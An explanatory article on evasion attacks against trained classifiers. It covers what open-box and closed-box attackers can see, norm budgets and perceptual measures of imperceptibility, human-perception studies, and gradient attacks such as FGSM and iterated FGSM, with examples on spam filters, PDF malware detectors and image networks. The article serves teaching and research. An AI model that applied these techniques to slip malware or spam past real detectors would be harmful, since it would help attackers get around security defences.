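# Imperceptible Evasion Attacks on Classifiers: Open-Box and Closed-Box Settings

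## What is an evasion attack, and what can each attacker see?

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes an already trained classifier mislabel it. In the best-known case, someone shifts the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the picture correctly now mislabels it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The term also covers a spam email with a few extra words, or a malicious PDF file with some harmless objects added. These changes may be visible, but the email still advertises its product and the malware still runs.

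In an evasion attack, the attacker controls only the inputs to a classifier that is already in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model before anyone relies on it.

The difficulty of an evasion attack depends largely on what the attacker can see. An open-box attacker has the model itself, including its architecture and weights. A closed-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Most papers call these settings "white-box" and "black-box".

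### From an input to a label

A classifier is a function from a list of numbers to a label. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so the input x is a list of 784 numbers. For each class k the network computes a raw number called a logit, z_k(x). A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

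The predicted label is the class with the highest score. A score of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right nine times in ten, though people often read the scores as confidence.

The loss measures how wrong an answer is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −log p_y(x), where y is the true class and p_y(x) is its score. The loss is about 0.01 when that score is 0.99 and about 4.6 when the score is 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss over many examples.

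The attacker keeps the weights fixed and asks how the loss responds to the input. The answer is the gradient with respect to the input, ∇L, which has one entry for each pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇L · δ

so an attacker who has the gradient knows which way to push all 784 pixels at once. It costs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about the same work as training on a single image.

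The decision boundary between "3" and "7" is the set of inputs for which the two classes tie for the top score. An evasion attack has to move the input across this boundary. With only two classes, a single function g(x) can determine the label, which is "malicious" when g is positive and "legitimate" when it is negative. The boundary is where g equals zero. In a linear classifier, g(x) = w · x + b, so the boundary is flat and the gradient is the weight vector w everywhere. In a deep network, the boundary curves and the gradient changes from point to point, so an attacker usually has to recompute the gradient as the input changes.

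### The attack as an optimisation problem

The standard formulation looks for the most damaging change within a limit:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ a valid image

The perturbation δ is the difference between the altered input and the original. The bars stand for a norm, a measure of size such as the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is the perturbation budget. The attack as written is untargeted: any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a label t, say "speed limit" for a picture of a stop sign, and minimises L(x + δ, t) under the same limits. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but the reverse doesn't hold, so the targeted goal is the more demanding. (The vocabulary isn't uniform. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, use "targeted" for an attack on particular samples or users and call the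 choice of wrong label "error specificity".)

The formulation assumes that the true label of x + δ is still y, but nothing in the mathematics enforces this. The budget is a proxy for human judgment, and a large enough budget would let the attacker paint over the stop sign, which would change the true label.

A related problem turns the question round and asks for the smallest change that alters the label:

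minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to the label of x + δ being wrong (or being t)

The two problems are easy to confuse because both depend on the distance from an image to the nearest wrong label. If that distance is 0.3, an attack with a budget of 0.4 can succeed and one with a budget of 0.2 can't. But the adversarial examples differ. The smallest change stops just past the boundary, where the classifier is nearly undecided, while an attacker with a fixed budget can use all of it and end up well inside the wrong region. The results are also measured differently, as a distance for each image when the attacker seeks the smallest change and as a success rate when the budget is fixed.

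### From spam filters to deep networks

The smallest-change version of the attack came first, in work on email spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied a naive Bayes spam filter, which adds up the evidence from each word and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Altering a word lowers the total by a known amount, but it also costs the spammer something because the message sells less well. The spammer therefore wants the cheapest set of alterations that brings the total under the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues called the resulting message the "minimum cost camouflage" and gave an algorithm for finding it. In their model, the spammer sends it only if getting through is worth more than the alterations cost.

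Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that a spammer knows the filter completely. They studied an attacker who can only submit messages and learn whether the filter blocks them, years before anyone tried such a label-only attack on a deep network. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time. When the filter's decision flips, the attacker knows that the last feature changed has a nonzero weight. The attacker then finds the relative weight of every other feature by varying it until the decision flips again. For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets arbitrarily close to the smallest change that evades the filter, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially.

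The first general method based on gradients appeared in 2013, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, posted online in 2017). It applies to any classifier, linear or not, whose function g has a gradient. The attacker moves the sample downhill on g while staying within a fixed maximum distance of the original. The goal is a confident mistake, because a defender could undo an attack that barely crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly.

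Biggio and colleagues ran a realistic test on malware in PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless documents. The classifiers counted keywords in each file's structure. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing an object tends to corrupt a PDF. Adding 5 to 10 was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. In a second test, the attacker knew only the type of classifier and the features, so they trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target and designed the attack against the substitute. The success rate against the target dropped only slightly.

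Neural networks seemed harder to evade in the same test, but only because g was so flat far from the boundary that its gradient gave the attacker almost no direction. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that moved the malicious file towards known harmless ones, the search could progress again and evasion became much more frequent.

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the effect in deep image-recognition networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by Euclidean length, that would make the network give it a label they had chosen. AlexNet, which had won the main image-recognition contest the year before, labelled all the photographs in one altered set "ostrich", though they were hard to tell from the originals.

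Szegedy and colleagues compared their changes with random noise on handwritten digits. The noise was more than ten times larger and left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly, while it got none of the adversarial examples right. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size, and trying random changes is a poor way to find a direction that fools the network. They also noticed that an example made for one network often fooled another, which is why an attacker with no access to the target has a chance of succeeding.

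Because the images were so striking, many later papers treat this work as the start of the field. Biggio and Roli object that the field began about ten years earlier, and that researchers on deep networks rediscovered things already known from work on spam and malware. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same weakness as deep networks.

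### What the attacker gets to see

Attack methods differ largely because attackers can see different things about the model. Suppose a model gives a photograph the scores cat 0.71, fox 0.20 and dog 0.06, with the rest spread over other classes. The attacker darkens a few pixels and the score for cat falls to 0.69. An attacker with the gradient could have predicted that drop. One who sees only the scores learns of it afterwards, and can keep the change and try another. One who sees only the label gets "cat" both times and can't tell whether the change helped.

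The attacker with the most access has the model's weights and gradients. A company that puts a published image model into a product unchanged gives this access to anyone who downloads the same file. Vassilev and colleagues concede that full knowledge is a very strong assumption. The main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case.

Any attacker with less access than that is closed-box. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 published attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker has to work with. In the closed-box setting that reveals the most, the attacker sees the model's scores for all classes. The paper's example is a model that runs on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the weights. The attacker can still query the model without limit.

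Commercial services usually return scores for only some of their labels. Google's Cloud Vision has tens of thousands of labels but reports scores for only a few likely ones, and Clarifai's models return at most 200. Even a single score gives an attacker more information than a label alone, because the score changes when the input does. Suya and colleagues call this partial access the most likely situation for attacks on deployed classifiers, yet they found only one published attack designed for it.

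Other systems return only a label, such as a face-recognition check that reports "match" or "mismatch". The model nearly always computes a score, but the operator can apply a threshold and keep the score private. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a study of detectors for malicious Windows programs, describes this as common practice. The NIST taxonomy calls attacks that use scores "score-based" and attacks that use only labels "decision-based". Decision-based attacks are also called "label-only".

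The last kind of attacker cannot see any of the target's outputs before attacking. For example, someone who writes malware for a particular victim may have no way to test it on that victim's filter first. In this setting, the attacker uses a pure transfer attack, making an adversarial example on their own surrogate model and then sending it to the target.

Attackers also differ in how many queries they can make. Providers charge for queries and limit their rate, and thousands of near-identical images from one account may raise suspicion. An attacker who can make a million queries may be able to do much more than one who sees the same scores but can make only a hundred.

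### Data and ready-made models

Besides feedback from the target, attackers can use their own data, which matters most when feedback is scarce. Of the four axes in the taxonomy of Suya and colleagues, two describe the target (whether it answers queries, and how much each answer contains) and two describe the attacker's data.

An attacker's data can vary in quality and quantity. Quality here means overlap with the data behind the target. An attacker may have samples from the same distribution with the same labels, samples that match only in part, or unrelated samples. Quantity is judged by whether there is enough data to train a useful model. Someone attacking a face-recognition system might have a handful of photographs taken under exactly the right conditions, which are high-quality data but far too few to train a useful model.

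An attacker with no images can still benefit from millions of them by downloading a pretrained model that somebody else trained on them. Suya and colleagues treat access to such models as an extra axis for classifying attackers, and grade the attacker by the data used to train the downloaded model. They caution that good public models are plentiful for images but may not be in other domains, especially security-critical ones.

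Many attacks assume a surrogate model trained on the same distribution as the target. But a real attacker is more likely to have many roughly similar pictures from the internet, and the 2023 survey found no published attacks for that combination.

### Cases in between

Many real attackers fit neither label. The NIST taxonomy has a middle category, "gray-box", for attackers with partial knowledge, for example those who know the architecture but not the weights, or who have the features and similar data but not the model. The attacker with 100 PDF files was a gray-box attacker. Authors also use the labels differently. The 2018 malware study classifies attacks on a model that returns its score as "white-box", but most authors would now call them black-box. It is safer to ask what the attacker could read, how often, and what data they had.

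A "black-box" attacker also usually knows more than the term suggests. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker who queries an unknown system still knows what the system is for, and therefore roughly what kind of data it was trained on. The attacker must also know which changes can affect the system's output. Some malware detectors run a program and monitor its behavior, so adding code that never executes will not change their output, however many times the attacker tries. An attacker altering images already knows this, since the inputs are the pixels.

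## When does a change to an input count as imperceptible?

In most work on image classifiers, a change counts as imperceptible if its norm is below a budget. An attack may try thousands of candidate images, so researchers need a limit that a computer can check, and a norm takes one line of code to compute. Few researchers ask whether people would notice a change of that size. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used norms on pixel values. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had. Another fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

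### Norms and budgets

A colour image is a list of n values, three for each pixel, and the perturbation δ has one entry for each value. Researchers measure its size in four main ways:

‖δ‖₀ = the number of entries that are not zero

‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δ_i|

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δ_i²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δ_i|

The choice of norm largely determines what the altered picture looks like. An ℓ∞ limit caps how much each value can change but not how many values can change, so attacks usually alter the whole image slightly and leave something like film grain. Under an ℓ0 limit, the attacker can change only a few values, but by any amount, which tends to leave bright specks. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms both allow a trade between many small changes and a few large ones, but ℓ2 penalises large changes more because it squares each entry.

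A budget also needs a pixel scale. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many papers divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the first scale equals 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. The usual budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images, is 8/255. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, 4/255 and 8/255 are common, and papers on transfer attacks often allow 16/255. Work on MNIST digits often uses 0.3, or about 76 grey levels. Anyone can see a change that large, but the digit usually stays legible. A common ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

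Take a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a standard input size for ImageNet classifiers. It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 moves every value by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is

‖δ‖₂ = (8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.2

Adding a white square of 7 × 7 pixels to a black background is a change of almost the same length. It changes 147 values (three per pixel) by 1 each, and √147 is about 12.1. An ℓ2 budget of 12.2 therefore allows both a faint grain over the whole photograph and a plainly visible white square.

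Engineers often give the size of a distortion as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. On the 0-to-1 scale it is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE = ‖δ‖₂²/n

If every value changes by ε, the mean squared error (MSE) is ε². The PSNR is about 30 dB at ε = 8/255 and 24 dB at 16/255, and each further doubling of ε lowers it by another 6 dB. But for a given image size, PSNR depends only on the ℓ2 norm of the change, so the white square also has a PSNR of about 30 dB.

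The ℓ1 norm has the same problem. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) required attacks to keep every single change below a cap c, as well as keeping ‖δ‖₁ below a budget B. On ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, with B = 20 and c = 4/255, adding the cap lowered one attack's success rate only from 89% to 85%. For perturbations of about equal ℓ1 size, the largest change in a typical uncapped perturbation was about 117 levels out of 255, compared with 4 levels in a capped one, which spread its total over roughly eight times as many values.

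Norms can also rule out changes that nobody sees. Suppose a photograph has a sharp vertical edge between black and white, running from top to bottom, and someone shifts the picture sideways by one pixel. Along the edge, 224 pixels flip from one extreme to the other. The change has an ℓ∞ size of 1, almost 32 times the budget of 8/255, and an ℓ2 length of at least 25.9, more than twice the 12.2 in the example above. Most photographs have softer edges, but the shift still exceeds the ℓ∞ budget if any two neighbouring pixels in a row differ by more than 8 levels.

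### Perceptual distances

Researchers on image compression met these problems long before anyone attacked a neural network, and one of their answers was the structural similarity index, or SSIM. It compares two images through small windows, for example 7 × 7 pixels, and averages the results. For one window,

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁)/(μ² + μ′² + C₁)] × [(2σσ′ + C₂)/(σ² + σ′² + C₂)] × [(s + C₃)/(σσ′ + C₃)]

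Here μ and μ′ are the mean values in the two windows, σ and σ′ are the standard deviations, and s is the covariance. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ keep the fractions from becoming unstable when a window is almost uniform. The three factors compare brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark, and identical images score 1. The same grain lowers SSIM much more in a clear sky than in grass, where the pixel values already vary a lot, which roughly matches how people see it. But SSIM compares pixels at the same position, so a small shift of the image lowers the score.

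LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the internal activations that two images produce in a trained network, often AlexNet, instead of their pixels. At several layers, it rescales the activations, takes the squared differences, weights them and averages over the image. The weights were fitted to human judgments about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a greater distance.

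Another approach measures how different the colours look. Equal steps in red, green and blue values don't look equally large, so colour scientists devised coordinates, and later a distance formula called CIEDE2000, under which equal distances look roughly equal. An attacker who limits this distance can still make large changes to the red, green and blue values of colours where the eye is less sensitive to such changes. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) builds attacks on this idea.

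Changing the constraint also changes how the attack runs. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker takes a step that raises the loss and then clips every value back to within ε of the original. No such simple rule gives the nearest image with an acceptable LPIPS or SSIM. Both can be differentiated, however, so the attacker can put the distance d into the objective as a penalty:

maximise L(x + δ, y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x + δ) − ε)

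The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for exceeding the limit. If the final image still exceeds it, the attacker shrinks δ until the image is within the limit, then checks that the classifier is still wrong. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2021) uses this method to attack classifiers within an LPIPS limit. One of the colour attacks of Zhao and colleagues instead alternates between steps that raise the loss when the classifier is right and steps that reduce the colour distance when it is wrong.

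Because LPIPS depends on a neural network, an attacker who optimises against it may find an image that looks clearly altered but still has a small LPIPS distance.

Researchers also use these distances to check attacks that ran under an ordinary ℓ∞ budget. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) does so for a large set of altered images meant for testing detectors of AI-generated images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) measures perturbations that change a model's confidence but not its answer. These aren't evasion attacks, but they are computed in much the same way, and the paper includes two harmless edits for comparison.

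| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS (0 = identical) | Mean SSIM (1 = identical) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Attack at 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Attack at 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| High-quality JPEG copy | 0.006 | 0.967 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues |
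| Two-pixel crop, then resize | 0.074 | 0.696 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues |

The two results at 8/255 are close, although the images and target models were different. At 16/255 the LPIPS distance is more than twice as large. The crop shows that both measures can mislead. Its LPIPS is about the same as the attack's and its SSIM is far worse, yet few people would object to a photograph that had lost two pixels at the border.

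Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that a minority of their altered images show visible changes on close inspection, and they "make no claim of invisibility". Eddoubi and colleagues don't call any of the changes in their dataset imperceptible, including those at 8/255, because a lower distance doesn't mean that people can't see the change. Shirian and colleagues give the same caution about their capped attack, which cut the median LPIPS by about 68%.

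### What people notice

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested the usual perturbation budgets on people. They altered small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, keeping the ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size of each change within limits from earlier papers. In online studies, participants often gave the original and the altered image different labels. A small norm therefore doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its meaning, let alone that the change goes unnoticed. Sen and colleagues object that people can notice a change in a normal-sized photograph long before they would label the photograph differently, and they designed their own experiment to find the point at which people start to notice.

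The experiment used three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels, and applied ten kinds of change to each. Eight were simple patterns, such as a square in the middle or scattered red dots, and two came from standard gradient attacks. Participants pressed one arrow key to strengthen the change and another to weaken it, and submitted the image at the point where it first looked different from the original. Four extra trials, in which the picture suddenly became very noisy, identified participants who weren't paying attention. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed these trials.

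If some norm described human vision, all the changes to a photograph that a person could just notice would have the same size under that norm. Sen and colleagues tested this for every norm at once with two patterns on a photograph of a cat. Each pattern changed 288 red values by equal amounts, with the dots scattered at random in one and placed around the cat's eyes in the other. At equal strength, the two patterns have the same size under every norm. But the median participant noticed the scattered dots when the red values changed by 62 levels, and the dots around the eyes when they changed by 37.

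Another result contradicts what any norm implies, because the larger change was harder to see. On the panda image, people noticed a change to every value at a median of 9.5 levels, but they noticed a change confined to a central square at a median of only 6. The researchers think this is probably because the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

The experiment also suggests how visible the usual budgets are. The fast gradient sign method, one of the two attacks, moves every value up or down by the same amount. On the panda, the median participant noticed this change when it totalled 1,068,581 levels, which is about 4 levels for each of the 268,203 values, or half the common budget of 8/255. Many participants never noticed a change to a single red value, even at 128 levels, although that change is much larger in the ℓ∞ norm.

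This was a strict test of imperceptibility, because participants watched the change grow step by step and could always go back to the original. Someone who sees only the altered picture would probably need a larger change to notice it.

SSIM, a distance between colour histograms and a distance between network activations also failed in this experiment. The median activation distance on the macaw was 1.8 for just-noticeable red dots and 13.6 for a just-noticeable gradient attack. A large distance is expected for the attack, because Sen and colleagues computed it on the same network that supplied the activations. The best approximation they found was the ℓ3 norm, which is rarely used, and even that varied considerably from one kind of change to another.

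SSIM did much better in a laboratory study, *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019). The study applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs, producing 360 altered images. Eighteen people saw each one beside the original and rated the damage from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". SSIM had a correlation of 0.94 with the average rating, and a measure called Most Apparent Distortion had one of 0.98. Many of the images that looked unaltered came from DeepFool, an attack that searches for a very small change.

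The two studies tested SSIM differently. The 360 images all came from gradient attacks, and the changes ranged from invisible to severe, so a measure could do well by ranking weak noise below strong noise. The arrow-key experiment tested whether very different kinds of change become visible at the same SSIM value. SSIM can therefore help compare the strengths of similar attacks, but a fixed SSIM limit doesn't guarantee that people will miss the change.

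A perturbation can also affect people's responses without changing what they think the picture shows. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two altered copies of the same photograph, side by side and with no time limit. In the most careful version, with 389 participants, the photograph belonged to neither of two chosen classes. For example, it might show an omelette, with one copy altered to shift networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to pick the copy that looked more like a cat or, in other blocks, more like a truck. Because both questions used the same pair, people couldn't do well by always choosing the noisier copy.

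At a budget of 2 levels out of 255, participants picked the copy that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The difference was statistically reliable, and the effect grew with the budget. A neural network that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose the favoured copy 85.3% of the time.

An effect of two percentage points is tiny, but it shows that changes of this size have some influence on people. It doesn't mean that anyone consciously saw the noise. People made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single altered images, even at 16 levels.

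### Undetectable, unsuspicious or unchanged in meaning

Papers often use "imperceptible" for at least three different standards. The strictest is that a person can't tell the altered image from the original when both are available. The arrow-key experiment and the laboratory ratings tested this. A weaker standard is that a person who sees only the altered image, as a moderator reviewing uploads normally does, finds nothing odd about it. Slight grain may easily meet this standard, since many ordinary photographs have some. The third standard requires only that the image still means the same thing to people, however obvious the alteration is.

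Confusing the first standard with the third can make an attack sound much stealthier than it is. One early attack on handwritten digits changed up to 14% of an image's pixels, often in important parts of the digit. The paper concluded that people could not perceive the changes, because they still gave the original labels. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 100 of these digits to 200 people and asked which wrong label the machine had given each one. They reported that 89% of participants did better than chance.

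That figure overstates how well people did. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that it counts everyone who beat chance, however narrowly. On average, participants picked the machine's label for only 16% of the digits, when guessing would have given 11%. The digits were still recognizable, but the changes to them were plainly visible.

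The relevant standard depends on the attacker's goal. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most attackers don't need to meet the strictest standard, which requires the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. A thief unlocking a stolen phone can hold anything in front of the camera. Someone uploading a pirated film can tint it or add a border, as long as viewers still want to watch it. A person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a compelling real case that required the strictest standard and didn't find one.

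They concluded that a defence that works only against small perturbations may leave the easier attacks open, including the simplest, which is to try ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. They therefore argued that papers should say who the attacker is, what that person wants and which inputs they can produce.

Researchers usually defend small norm budgets as a lower bound on what an attacker can do. Suppose an attacker can upload any image file that still shows the same object. This set includes nearly every image within 8/255 of the original, and many others. If an attacker limited to the small budget can make a classifier fail on 60% of images, an attacker with the larger set can make it fail on at least about 60%. The small budget is also easy to test. Anyone can check in code whether a perturbation respects it, so two teams can compare results without recruiting people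 to judge whether images look suspicious, which is much harder to standardise.

A classifier that fails against perturbations within 8/255 isn't safe, but one that withstands them may still fail against a sticker or a rotation. Eddoubi and colleagues likewise describe their own dataset as a necessary but not sufficient test.

The reply also assumes that the attacker can make the small changes. Someone who uploads a file can, but someone who paints an object beside a road can't change each value in a car's camera image by 8 levels. The success rate at 8/255 is therefore not a lower bound on the success rate of an attacker who uses paint.

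### Sound, text and malware

Other kinds of input need other constraints. In audio, a small change in the waveform can still be audible in a quiet passage, so some attacks use masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible while it lasts and for a moment afterwards. The attacker calculates how loud a sound the original recording would hide at each frequency in each short stretch of time, and keeps the perturbation below that level.

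Text has no equivalent of a faint change, because a word is either there or it isn't. The number of edits is also a poor guide, since adding the single word "not" to "the food was good" reverses its meaning. Attackers therefore try to preserve meaning, usually by swapping in synonyms or adding typos that readers will mentally correct. Many use a language model to score how similar the original and altered sentences are. This score is only a proxy too, so careful researchers also ask people whether the meaning is still the same.

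Visibility hardly matters for malware, because people don't normally look at a program's bytes. The altered program has to run and do the same harm as the original. An attacker can add data that the program never reads, much as the 2013 attack on PDF files only added keywords. The attacker can also replace instructions with others that have the same effect. To check the result, the attacker runs both versions in an isolated environment and compares their behavior.

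## How does an attacker with the whole model compute an adversarial example?

Most open-box attacks on images use the gradient, but they differ in how often they compute it, which loss they use and how they keep the perturbation small. A linear classifier is the easiest to start with, because the best perturbation against it has an exact formula.

### The linear case

A linear classifier computes a score g(x) = w · x + b, so a perturbation δ changes the score by

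w · δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_nδ_n

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker choose each δ_i freely between −ε and ε. The product w_iδ_i is largest when δ_i has the same sign as w_i and the full size ε, which makes it ε|w_i|. The perturbation that raises the score the most is therefore

δ = ε · sign(w), which gives w · δ = ε Σ|w_i| = ε‖w‖₁

To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign.

Take a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels again, with its 150,528 values, and suppose that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is about 1,505. With ε = 8/255, the aligned perturbation moves the score by 0.0314 × 1,505, or about 47. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change (one standard deviation) is

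ε × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.12

Both perturbations change every value by 8 levels, but the aligned one moves the score 388 times as far. If the classifier converts its score g to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), a score of 5 gives its original answer a probability of 99.3%. The random-sign perturbation barely changes that probability, while the aligned one lowers the score to −42, which gives the opposite answer a probability of almost 100%.

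The gap grows with the size of the image, because the aligned change is proportional to n and the random one to √n. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, the aligned change is only 28 times as large as the random one.

The same reasoning gives the best perturbation for other norms. Under an ℓ2 budget, it is ε · w/‖w‖₂, which changes each value in proportion to its weight. Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker changes only the value with the largest weight until it reaches the end of its valid range, then moves to the value with the next largest weight. This is why ℓ1 attacks tend to make a few large changes.

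Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made the argument for the ℓ∞ case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested it on logistic regression, a linear classifier, that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Applying the formula with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% on the original digits to 99%.

They then extended the argument to deep networks. Designers build these networks largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because that makes the networks easier to train. The most common part, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If the whole network is roughly linear around an image, many small changes to the pixels add up as they do in the example.

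This linear account explains why random noise has so little effect and why simple classifiers have the same weakness as deep ones. It also predicts that adversarial examples fill broad regions, so an attacker doesn't have to hit an exact point. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit along one adversarial direction, the classifier kept giving the wrong label over a wide range of ε.

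Radial basis functions respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, so they are far from linear. A network of them mislabelled 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. A maxout network, which is built from linear pieces, mislabelled 89.4% of the digits made to fool it, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Where the linear account fails

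A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to find every point where a straight line crosses from one piece to the next. They then drew lines from test images to adversarial versions of those images. The lines crossed many pieces, whereas each would stay inside a single piece if the linear account were literally true. They also usually crossed more pieces than lines of the same length in random directions.

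Crossing many pieces wouldn't matter much if they all had nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradients. On average, the gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along such lines, which counts against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

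In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues also found that some adversarial perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, even though a linear model's loss would fall in that direction.

These results show that the linear account is not exact. But an attacker only needs the loss to rise, and it can rise even as the gradient changes along the path. Mądry and colleagues also report that, for small budgets, the loss is often linear enough for a single gradient step to find nearly the same examples as many steps. So many small changes still add up, but the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide to which changes raise the loss as the budget grows.

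### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also from the 2014 paper, treats the network as linear near the image and puts the gradient in place of the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the true label y with respect to the input. The attacker then raises each input value by ε where the gradient is positive, lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative, and clips any value that has left the valid range. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target label t and reverses the direction of each change before clipping.

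FGSM is used to maximize the loss within an ℓ∞ budget, and it needs one gradient evaluation per image. The result is exact for logistic regression, apart from the clipping, but only approximate for a deep network. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can leave out the sign and add ε · ∇L/‖∇L‖₂ instead. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists this variant as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

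In the original experiments, FGSM with ε = 0.1 made a convolutional network mislabel 87% of CIFAR-10 images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the pixel values first, so this ε isn't directly comparable with the budgets used on CIFAR-10 today. They also fooled GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, by changing the pixel values of a photograph by no more than the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), VGG-19, an older ImageNet network, was 98% confident that a photograph showed a robin, until Guo, Qian and colleagues changed the photograph with FGSM at 4/255.

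### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single large step with many small ones and recomputed the gradient after each:

x_{t+1} = Clip(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)))

The clipping puts every value back within ε of the original and within the valid range. With a budget of 8 levels, a value that started at 100 has to stay between 92 and 108, and one that started at 252 between 244 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by one level per step. They took 10 steps for a budget of 8 levels and 20 for a budget of 16, with one gradient evaluation per step. They named the attack the basic iterative method, but many papers call it iterated FGSM or I-FGSM.

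FGSM halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a budget of only 2 levels, but larger budgets hardly reduced it further until 32 levels. Beyond that, accuracy fell towards zero, probably because the noise was destroying the picture. On the same images, the iterated attack reduced accuracy more than FGSM did at every budget below 48 levels.

A targeted version, aimed at the class with the lowest score, was even stronger. At 8 levels, it left none of the 102 photographs in one sample correctly labeled, while the untargeted version left 27 of 102, though in a different random sample.

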